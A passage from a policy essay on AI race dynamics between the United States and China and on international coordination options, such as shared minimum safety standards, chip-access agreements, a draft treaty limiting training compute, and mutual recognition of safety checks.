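which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. It can afford to be more careful when it is further ahead or when the two sides are less hostile.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and wins. The chance of disaster is 70 per cent. The leader's expected payoff is 0.3 and the follower's is 0.

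Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include regulation, but it is easy to add. Suppose the leader's government requires safety of 0.8 and the follower's government requires nothing. The follower can now win with safety just under 0.5. The chance of disaster drops from 70 per cent to just over 50 per cent, but the leader's payoff drops from 0.3 to 0.

| Minimum safety rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
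|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | leader | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5, leader only | follower | just under 0.2 | 0 | just under 0.2 |
| 0.8, leader only | follower | just under 0.5 | 0 | just under 0.5 |
| 0.8, both | leader | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A leading state would refuse to be the only one bound by the rule, even if it fully understood the danger. At this level of enmity, it places no value on its rival's success, so it gains nothing from the added safety. Someone who did not care which country won would support the rule.

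The case for a moderate one-sided rule is even weaker. If the leader has to keep to a safety level of 0.5, the follower wins with a level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises above 80 per cent. In this example, a one-sided rule makes the world safer only if it requires a level above 0.6.

A one-sided rule also fails when the rivals are less hostile. With enmity of 0.5 and no rule, the leader would choose safety of 0.6. A rule requiring 0.8 from the leader alone would let the follower win with safety just under 0.5, so the world would be less safe and the leader's payoff would fall from 0.6 to about 0.25. If the rule covered both sides, the leader could win with complete safety because the follower could no longer undercut it. The follower would benefit too, as its payoff would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. When enmity is total, however, the follower gains nothing from a shared rule and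 has no reason to accept it.

The model is harsher than reality in that each team chooses its safety level only once, whereas a real government could relax its rule in time if it saw a follower catching up. The prospect of relaxation is itself a problem for safety, but it means a leader can try a national minimum rule without committing itself to losing the race.

### Information, numbers and the temptation to gamble

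Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions, while teams that know neither capability take moderate precautions.

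The information in the model is about how capable each team is, not whether it keeps its promises, so this is not necessarily an argument against letting inspectors into AI labs. An inspector could in principle confirm that a lab had completed its safety tests without revealing how good its AI models were, but in practice this is hard because the test results often show what an AI model can do. Governments already know roughly where they stand from public rankings, so keeping capability secret may no longer be possible. Learning that they are far apart can also calm rivals.

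More competitors usually make disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster under full information rises from 67 to 83 per cent, because the best two of five tend to be closer together than two teams alone. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. A minimum safety standard in each country would stop these developers from undercutting their compatriots by going below it. Armstrong and colleagues go further and suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce both the number of competitors and the enmity between them.

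*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they have learned how to make it safer. In the model, a longer lead never makes the leader less careful, but a gap between the rivals can be more dangerous than a tie. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, and the danger would fall if it drew level. A state that tries to extend its lead may therefore face a dangerous period before its rival gives up, if the rival ever does.

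Stafford and colleagues also caution that better safety methods may not ease the race by themselves. If states have been avoiding the riskiest versions of a technology, making those versions safer can tempt states to use them. The extra risk-taking can offset part of the safety gain or even exceed it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such races, based on the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

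The data did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were ahead also seemed more careful than those behind, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that one competitor's recklessness makes the other more reckless, and weaker evidence that falling behind does. The players were also individuals in a short game, without the ministries and intelligence services that advise governments.

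### How large the American lead is

In these models, how cautious a leader can be depends on the size of its lead, so the real figure matters. The average of seven months comes from Epoch AI's combined index of capability. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model released by then and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, which implies a gap of about eight months.

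Estimates from 2026 are similar. CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In November, Dan Wang put the lead of American labs at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. The four-month gap between open-weight and closed models points to a shorter lead, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. Four to nine months is a fair range. All these figures compare publicly available models, and neither country's labs release everything they have.

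Other measures make the lead look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Abiri, using earlier figures, writes that the gap shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months and concludes that leads in AI do not last. But a follower can stay seven months behind and still score almost as well, especially if the best models are close to the maximum score on a test. Each American advantage disappears within months, but American labs have kept the lead since 2023 by using those months to build the next one. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University nevertheless calls the lead "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

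In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 0.3, as in the example above, is 30 per cent of the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If complete safety took two years of extra work, a seven-month lead would be about 0.3. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take, but seven months is not much if Amodei is right that the world needs an extra year or two.

If American labs slowed down, their lead over Chinese labs might shrink by less than the time they lost. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. They cannot distill an American model that does not exist yet, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. It would not stop them, because they also have excellent researchers and ideas of their own.

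### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to extend their lead over China in AI to 12 to 24 months by 2028, partly through tighter export controls on chips. Its main concern is what an authoritarian government would do with the best AI. Repression has always needed large numbers of people to watch, arrest and punish others, and those people can refuse. AI could do much of that work without them. The Chinese government could also use a lead in AI to get ahead in weapons, chips and biotechnology.

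Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety because companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A country with a comfortable lead can adopt strict rules without falling behind and negotiate from a stronger position. This agrees with the main result of *Racing to the Precipice*, that the leader's safety rises with its lead.

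If the outcome of the race depends on how safe the winner is, the safety record of Chinese labs is a further reason to worry about who wins. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results of safety tests as of 2025. When CAISI applied a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures concern misuse and openness rather than loss of control, and Chinese labs may run tests that they do not publish.

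Anthropic has an interest in this, since it competes with Chinese companies. Its argument also depends on the leading state using its lead to work on safety. A lead gives a state time to be cautious, but someone still has to require caution, because a state that has worked hard to get two years ahead may find reasons to keep the whole lead. Amodei himself only began to argue for a general slowdown four months after Anthropic published its paper.

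### The case against racing

A state could also be wrong to think that racing serves its interests. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate other states, that national security therefore depends on who gets it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. People who accept all four see a prisoner's dilemma like the one between two firms. A state gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races.

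Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these payoffs leave out most of the danger to the racing state. It might lose control of its own AI, or someone might seize the technology and misuse it. A rival that expected to be permanently dominated might also start a war to prevent it. Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 points to 2, and of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Restraint is then better than racing if the rival holds back (3 points against 2), but still worse if the rival races (0 against 1).

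Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too, so it needs reassurance more than a threat of punishment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they doubt that any opponent is certain to, and they point out that a state's conduct affects its rival's.

The payoffs change only if leaders take the dangers seriously. A government that thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny will still see a prisoner's dilemma and race, and a rival that knows this will race too. Evidence of danger could promote cooperation as much as diplomacy, provided both governments believe it.

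Rendall and colleagues argue that because governments can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capability, two states might each expect to win a war against the other. A state might also fear that its rival's AI could soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that some experts expect countermeasures to defeat such systems, but the fear alone could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

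They also say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American race could create the opponent it was supposed to beat. This supports what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about rivals, though not independently, since both are among its authors. Anthropic points out that Beijing has invested tens of billions of dollars in AI and chips. That is strong evidence that China wants to be a leading AI power, but it does not show that China would give up safety to reach superintelligence first. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects competition between the two countries to intensify as artificial general intelligence gets closer, so China's present restraint may not last.

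Abiri thinks that weakening safety rules would harm a country's national security even if its rival never slowed down. Advanced capabilities spread quickly, so if a country builds dangerous tools without safeguards, its enemies will soon have them too. Fewer safeguards would also make it easier for small groups to develop biological weapons. This is a good argument for security and misuse rules that a country can adopt alone, but it does not show that a country can safely spend two years on alignment while its rival spends none.

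Much depends on whether China would slow down if the United States did. Anthropic thinks American negotiators are most likely to get China to agree if the United States is far ahead, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that pulling ahead will make China less likely to agree. Under either view, the United States has no reason to put off asking. It can offer to accept a limit that takes effect only if China accepts it too and both can check compliance, and it gives up none of its lead while it waits for a reply.

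## One minimum standard adopted by several states

Under a multinational floor, two governments adopt and enforce the same minimum safety requirement, so neither country's developers can get ahead by going below it. In the race model from the previous section, if both sides must keep safety at 0.8 or above and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the follower can no longer win by being less safe, so the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

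A minimum standard shared by several states requires more of each state than a declaration does. In Seoul in 2024, governments announced a plan to identify the points at which risks from frontier AI would become severe (Belfield reproduces the text). The plan did not require any state to change its laws, and no state would have lost much by abandoning it.

A minimum standard is also less demanding than full harmonisation, in which every state applies the same law, as members of the European Union do with the AI Act. Each state writes its own law and can make it stricter than the common minimum. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) applies this idea to hardware. States that sign an agreement would hold their chipmakers to requirements at least as strong as the American ones.

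### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a minimum standard that many states could adopt. An International AI Organization would certify states, not companies or individual models. This approach, called jurisdictional certification, draws partly on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards and audits how well each government oversees its airlines, but leaves penalties to states. The American aviation regulator, for example, can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that country's oversight inadequate.

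The AI organisation would first write a standard with national regulators and companies, since a few private firms have most of the technical expertise. The standard would cover threats to public safety, on which states largely agree, and could leave matters such as privacy to national law.

Trager and colleagues sketch a standard under which a company would need a licence to develop and deploy a model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations. The company would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to its regulator beforehand, and either the company or an outside party would assess the risks. Firms that train large models would also need to be licensed themselves, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms, so a developer could not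 easily avoid the rules by using someone else's machines.

The organisation would then examine each state, which would have to show that it had passed a suitable law and could enforce it. The Financial Action Task Force, which monitors measures against money laundering, already assesses countries this way, using 11 practical outcomes. Each state's regulator would inspect its companies. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to inspect them instead, but would still impose any penalties itself.

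Using national regulators helps protect secrets. Inspectors at a frontier lab may learn about its algorithms and training methods, which rival governments would like to have. Even the standard could reveal how efficient the best algorithms are, because a sensible limit on computation depends on that efficiency. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a limit without giving the technical reason, much as governments share intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without revealing their sources. Other states would probably be slower to accept an unexplained limit.

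The weakness of this arrangement is that each government polices its own labs. Governments rarely want their airlines to cut corners on safety, but a government in an AI race may inspect its leading lab leniently so that the lab can move faster. An auditor who studies a country's laws and general record could easily miss a single lenient decision about an important model.

Member states would enforce certification through trade restrictions. Each member would allow the sale of an AI product only if every jurisdiction in the product's supply chain had a certificate. Suppose a developer in an uncertified state trains a model, and a company elsewhere builds it into accounting software. Neither could sell its product in member states, so the software company would have a reason to choose another model. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips and AI models to uncertified states.

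Members might still hesitate to punish a valuable trading partner. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could eventually require each state to write the trade restrictions into its own law. A state that did not would lose its certificate, so enforcement would continue unless members agreed to change the rules. An agreement with this requirement would be harder to start, and if one or two large markets left, others might follow. But Trager and colleagues cite research by Hoffman and others which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

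### Why the plan leaves out military AI

The plan covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues focused on civilian AI because private companies were doing most of the frontier work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. A second reason was that governments were already discussing civilian rules, whereas arms control is slow and often fails.

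The exclusion depends on who controls the development of a system, so a company's general-purpose model would have to meet the standard even if an army later used it, as China's army does with DeepSeek's models. As long as companies build the best models, a civilian standard would cover much of the AI that armies want. The standard would also apply to models that a lab trains and keeps for its own research, which the European Union's AI Act leaves out.

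However, the exclusion lets governments avoid the standard just when they are most likely to want to. A government that expected the next model to decide the balance of power could take over the project, and the standard would no longer apply. Import bans would not deter it, because a secret military project exports nothing. Its rivals would know this and might start projects of their own.

Trager and colleagues hope that civilian rules will influence military practice, partly because armies and companies share suppliers. This could well happen with reliability, since armies want reliable weapons. But an army that fears falling behind is much less likely to follow civilian developers in accepting delays.

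A minimum standard for civilian AI can therefore keep countries from losing sales or firms to rivals with laxer rules, but it addresses strategic rivalry only while frontier AI stays in private hands. To address that rivalry once governments develop frontier AI themselves, states would have to limit government projects too, or control something that both armies and companies need.

### Chips as the reward for good regulation

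Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use access to advanced chips, which armies and companies both need, to enforce safety standards for frontier AI. An International AI Agency would write the standards and check whether states were applying them. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield borrows this restriction from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards. The agency would monitor companies and data centres more directly than the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, and might eventually inspect them.

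The threat to withhold chips is strong because the supply chain is concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state cannot protect itself by stockpiling, since new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. The agreement would also leave most chip trade alone, as fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips is advanced enough to be covered. Belfield expects the chip-producing countries to take part because they would not want weak rules to draw developers to a "compute haven", as low taxes draw money to tax havens.

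The agreement would develop from existing export controls in four phases. First, companies would report transfers of advanced chips to a registry, with a unique number for each chip. Second, members would record who was responsible for each chip at every stage and carry out random audits. Third, they would require security features in the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the fourth phase.

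Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and worries about espionage. The agreement could then influence chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but it would not bind America's main competitor. China would at least have a way to regain access to chips, whereas the export controls that Belfield described in 2024 offered it nothing in return for better regulation.

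The offer becomes less valuable as China's own chip industry improves. A government that suspects the United States of trying to hold it back may also doubt that the chips would keep coming. Other countries might resent the agreement, as some resent the nuclear treaty, for dividing the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not.

### A treaty that prohibits large training runs

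*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead together. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than people at all mental work. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so their common minimum standard consists mostly of prohibitions on both governments and companies.

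| Computation used | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| up to 10²² FLOP | no report or approval needed |
| more than 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | the state reports the code, data and planned computation beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing; developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| more than 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |
| more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | prohibited |

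Trager and colleagues would require a licence for training AI models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while Scher and colleagues would ban it. The limit was already below the frontier when Scher and colleagues proposed the ban, since training DeepSeek-V3 had taken about three times as much compute. A technical body could make exceptions to the ban for uses it considered safe, such as medical systems and self-driving cars.

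To enforce the limits, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Working efficiently, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a slightly smaller, undeclared cluster could train small models but would find a prohibited run impractical. States would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

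The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions, so nobody could permanently raise the limits unless both agreed. Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. If any state, member or not, appeared to be building superintelligence, treaty members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its data centres.

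This treaty would restrain strategic rivalry much more than a minimum standard for civilian AI, but it would also require far greater sacrifices. Scher and colleagues accept that it would surrender the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information and give up some benefits of AI, possibly for decades. They saw no political will for it in 2025.

Limits on computation also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, a training run at the same limit would achieve what had needed nine times as much computation. They therefore propose banning research into better algorithms as well. They also warn that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, states would have to restrict how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that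 AI had started to speed up AI development, so a treaty signed now might need those restrictions from the start.

### Why a state might stay out

When one country makes its developers more careful, every country faces less risk of a disaster, including those that have accepted no rule. Each may therefore prefer to stay out and leave the precautions to others. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many countries can overcome this problem when nobody can force them to join. The agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and that the others would want to carry out their threat against any that did.

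Suppose each country loses 5 points by following a common minimum standard, and each country that follows it adds 2 points of safety for every country, including itself. If three countries follow it, each gets 6 − 5 = 1 point. If one leaves, the other two would each get 4 − 5 = −1 by continuing, so they would rather abandon the standard too. The country that left then gets 0 instead of 1, so it does better to stay.

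With ten countries, each gets much more, 20 − 5 = 15 points. But if one leaves, the other nine still get 18 − 5 = 13 and don't want to give that up just to punish it. The country that left gets 18, 3 more than before. Every member can make the same calculation, so countries keep leaving until only three remain. Barrett finds that an agreement among the world's 200 or so countries can sustain itself only when the total gain from cooperating is small.

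Barrett concludes that keeping countries in an agreement is harder than making members obey it. At worst, a member that cheats acts as if it had left, so a threat that prevents departures also prevents cheating. This only works if the other members notice the cheating, which they may not do in the case of AI.

In theory, a minimum standard is more likely to hold if the United States and China are the only members. With two countries, the threat to stop cooperating is always credible, because neither wants to cooperate alone. Kolstad (2014) found that a country's size does not change its incentive to join an environmental agreement, but that coalitions of large countries achieve more than coalitions of small ones.

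However, Barrett assumes that countries are identical, whereas the United States is ahead of China. In the race model, a completely hostile follower gains nothing from a rule that lets the leader win safely. China might therefore want something in return, such as access to chips.

Each side could protect itself with a minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only when enough states have joined. Most environmental treaties have one, and Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice show in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* why even states tempted to stay out might agree to it. An AI treaty could require both the United States and China to join before it took effect, so neither would have to slow down alone. The clause would not stop a third country from staying out.

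### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentive

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, faced the same problem, because a country that stayed out would still benefit from the layer's repair. Almost every country nevertheless joined. Finke counts 197 ratifications and no withdrawals.

This was partly because the protocol banned trade in these chemicals between members and non-members. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) explains that such penalties make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the others are doing.

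In the example above, a country that stays out does 3 points better than one that joins. Suppose each member now refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal lowers an outsider's score by 1 point. If two countries have joined, an outsider loses only 2 points, so it stays out. If four have joined, it loses 4 points and does better to join. Each new member increases the loss from staying out, so the main difficulty is bringing together the first few.

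The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable penalty, which Barrett considers a crucial difference from the Montreal Protocol. Besides its trade restrictions, Montreal offered poor countries payments from rich ones for taking part. American industry also supported Montreal, and Trager and colleagues note that one likely reason was that it wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules.

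### Chips, model weights and remote access

Trade restrictions suited the Montreal Protocol because the chemicals it controlled were physical goods that had to cross borders. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. They are expensive, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Losing access to them would hurt almost any country that wanted its own frontier developers. China is a partial exception because it makes some of its own AI chips.

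Model weights are much harder to control, because anyone who has the file can copy it. A lab in an uncertified state could publish its weights and reach users in member states without having sales there to lose, which is also a problem for the European Union's market rules. Members would also struggle to identify products made with banned AI, since a car part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that trade rules would have to adapt.

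An import ban could still influence large companies. A member state could require every firm above a certain size to record which AI models it uses, and fine those that lie. Few banks or carmakers would risk a large fine to save money on a model. The ban would work mainly through company audits instead of border checks, and would not cover individuals and small firms.

Members can also put pressure on outsiders by restricting remote access. Most developers of closed models run them on computers they control and let customers use them over the internet, so they can cut off customers in a particular country. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would bar outsiders from buying AI chips but let them rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues add that members could also ban this rental and remote access to AI models.

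Such bans would make it more expensive for states to stay out, but the members' own companies would also lose customers. Some of those customers would switch to open-weight models, which are nearly as capable.

The trade penalty also has to exceed what a country gains by staying out. It probably does for a country that mainly wants to buy chips and AI services. A government that expects the first powerful AI to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to give up that chance for access to foreign markets. Trade restrictions could therefore spread a minimum standard to other countries once the United States and China had agreed on it, but those two would need other reasons to agree, such as fear of losing control of the technology.

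Getting other countries to join would still matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Whether a low floor would change anything

A minimum standard that every important state accepts may be too low to make much difference. Barrett quotes the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who argue that states comply with most treaties because states avoid deep cooperation that would need burdensome enforcement. A common standard for AI might only require tests that the leading labs already run. Many states could join it and few violate it while companies went on developing AI just as fast.

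Supporters can reply that states often start with a weak agreement and strengthen it later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed its members to research on the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. The IAEA's safeguards initially covered only research and small power reactors, but they now extend much further.

Agreeing on a minimum standard can take a long time. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed on its model rules for inspections 13 years after its founding. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) dates the first scientific warning about ozone to 1974 and the signing of the ozone treaty to 1987, also a gap of 13 years. AI is developing too quickly for governments to count on having that long.

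A weak agreement may also end before it becomes strong. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found a trade-off between narrow, demanding agreements that last a long time and broad, undemanding ones that soon end. They also found that a small coalition can grow large over time. Both results favour starting with a demanding rule and a few states, provided they include the states that matter most.

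A low minimum standard can make the leader safer even if the leader already exceeds it, because it also restricts the follower. In the race with a lead of 0.3 and complete hostility, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 when there is no rule. A shared minimum of 0.1 stops the follower from going below that level, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.4 and still win.

The first minimum standard should therefore include rules that make a stricter one possible. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures before the full treaty. A duty to report large training runs and the location of advanced chips would hardly slow anyone down, but it would give states the records they need to enforce a limit later. A duty to publish a safety policy might be just as easy to agree on, but would do much less to prepare for such a limit.

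## Accepting another state's safety checks as one's own

States that cannot agree on a common minimum may still agree to stop repeating each other's checks. Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's checks in place of its own. This can cover a state's rules, its supervision of firms, or both (Verdier, *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*, 2011). Nicolaidis and Shaffer, in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (2005), describe it as a transfer of authority from the host state, where a product is sold, to the home state, where it comes from. The transfer is reciprocal and always conditional.

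### Tests, certificates and rules

A state can accept another state's safety checks to different degrees. Suppose Japan requires AI models to refuse 99 per cent of a set of requests for help with biological weapons, while Britain requires 95 per cent. A British developer has a model that refuses 97 per cent and wants to sell it in Japan.

| Japan accepts | Refusals needed for sale in Japan | Who decides whether the model passes | Can the model be sold in Japan? |
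|---|---|---|---|
| nothing from Britain | 99% | Japan, from its own tests | no |
| British test results | 99% | Japan, from British data | no |
| British certificates | 99% | a British checker applying Japan's rule | no |
| British rules | 95% | a British checker applying Britain's rule | yes |

A common standard sets what a model must achieve, while recognition determines whose tests, judgement or rules count. If both countries adopted the 99 per cent standard, the model would fail in Britain too, but each country could still insist on running its own tests.

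The best-known case of one state having to accept another's product rules concerns Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. West Germany required such drinks to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol and refused to let an importer bring in the weaker cassis, as HSE University's *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung fur Branntwein* recounts. The European Court of Justice's *Cassis de Dijon* (1979) held that Germany could not apply its minimum to drinks "lawfully produced and marketed" in another member state, because a label showing the alcohol content would protect German drinkers well enough.

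Germany had warned the court that mutual recognition would make the lowest alcohol content allowed in any member state the standard for all of them. A lowest common standard matters far more for dangerous products than for liqueur, and the court let states keep rules they needed for purposes such as protecting public health. Almost any serious safety check on frontier AI would fall under that kind of exception. Governments that wanted to recognise each other's AI safety rules would therefore have to give up the power to insist on their own, which even the European Union's members kept for such purposes.

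### What chemical companies save

Accepting another state's test results requires much less. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data since 1981. If a laboratory in one country tests a chemical using the OECD's test guidelines and rules for good laboratory practice, every other country in the system must accept the data. Seven countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have also joined.

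Each government still decides for itself whether the chemical is safe enough to sell, so two governments can reach opposite decisions from the same pesticide study without breaking the agreement. They do have to trust the laboratory, so each country inspects its own laboratories, and inspectors from other countries evaluate its inspection programme every ten years. A country with good reason to doubt a laboratory can ask the government responsible for information about it, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*.

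The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) puts the net savings from its whole chemical safety programme at more than €309 million a year. Nearly all of this comes from tests that companies do not have to repeat, and two-thirds of it from pesticides. Testing a new pesticide costs about €21.5 million, and companies sell one in 3.5 regions of the world on average. The OECD assumed that without the system, each region after the first would make a company repeat 35 per cent of its tests. The extra cost per pesticide would then be

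2.5 × 0.35 × €21.5 million ≈ €18.8 million.

With 11 new pesticides a year, that comes to about €207 million. The whole programme costs about €8 million to run, so it would pay for itself many times over even if the 35 per cent figure, which comes from a survey of the industry, were far too high.

Mutual recognition would probably save AI developers relatively little money, since testing a model is cheap compared with building it. It might save them several weeks if they would otherwise have to satisfy one government after another. They would also show their unreleased models and methods to fewer foreign officials, which may matter more to them than the money saved.

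### Why certificates proved harder

In 1997 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognise each other's certificates in six sectors, including medicines, medical devices and telecommunications equipment. Each side kept its own standards. A European body would certify that a product met American rules, and an American body would do the same for European rules.

Recognising each other's certificates was more expensive than it might seem. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that certifiers had to learn two sets of standards, while companies still had to test their products against both and sometimes run separate production lines. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration and the workplace safety agency were reluctant to rely on foreign certifiers, and obstructed the agreement where they thought it would compromise their work. By 2004 the European Commission had concluded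 that agreements of this type were unattainable, and it favoured ones in which the two sides' standards were equivalent or, preferably, identical.

The failure helps to show that recognition lasts only if the two regulatory systems are similar enough for each government to accept the other's decisions, and if each government can deliver what it promises. European officials doubted that the United States could vouch for its many private testing bodies, so they insisted that the US government itself make the commitments, and the Commerce Department set up a new programme to oversee the testers. The same doubt would arise if foreign governments had to rely on the auditors that American AI companies are hiring under the White House accord.

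Even a capable government may be tempted to relax its own checks once a partner has agreed to accept them. Nicolaidis and Shaffer compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and conclude that recognition needs continuous monitoring, ways to settle disputes and a right to withdraw. They distinguish trust, which one official may have in another, from confidence, which comes from knowing how the other country's system works. Officials in Washington and London may trust each other because their countries are friendly, but they would still need inspections and shared records to have confidence in each other's checks.

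### The Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation had all of this, and mutual recognition still failed in one important case. The country where a company designs an aircraft certifies the design, and other countries' regulators examine some parts themselves and accept the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it later that month, relying on the FAA for much of the assessment.

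The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and Britain and EASA followed a day later. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but did so on 13 March. It cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA carried out its own review, including its own test flights, instead of simply accepting the FAA's decision, and gave its approval in January 2021.

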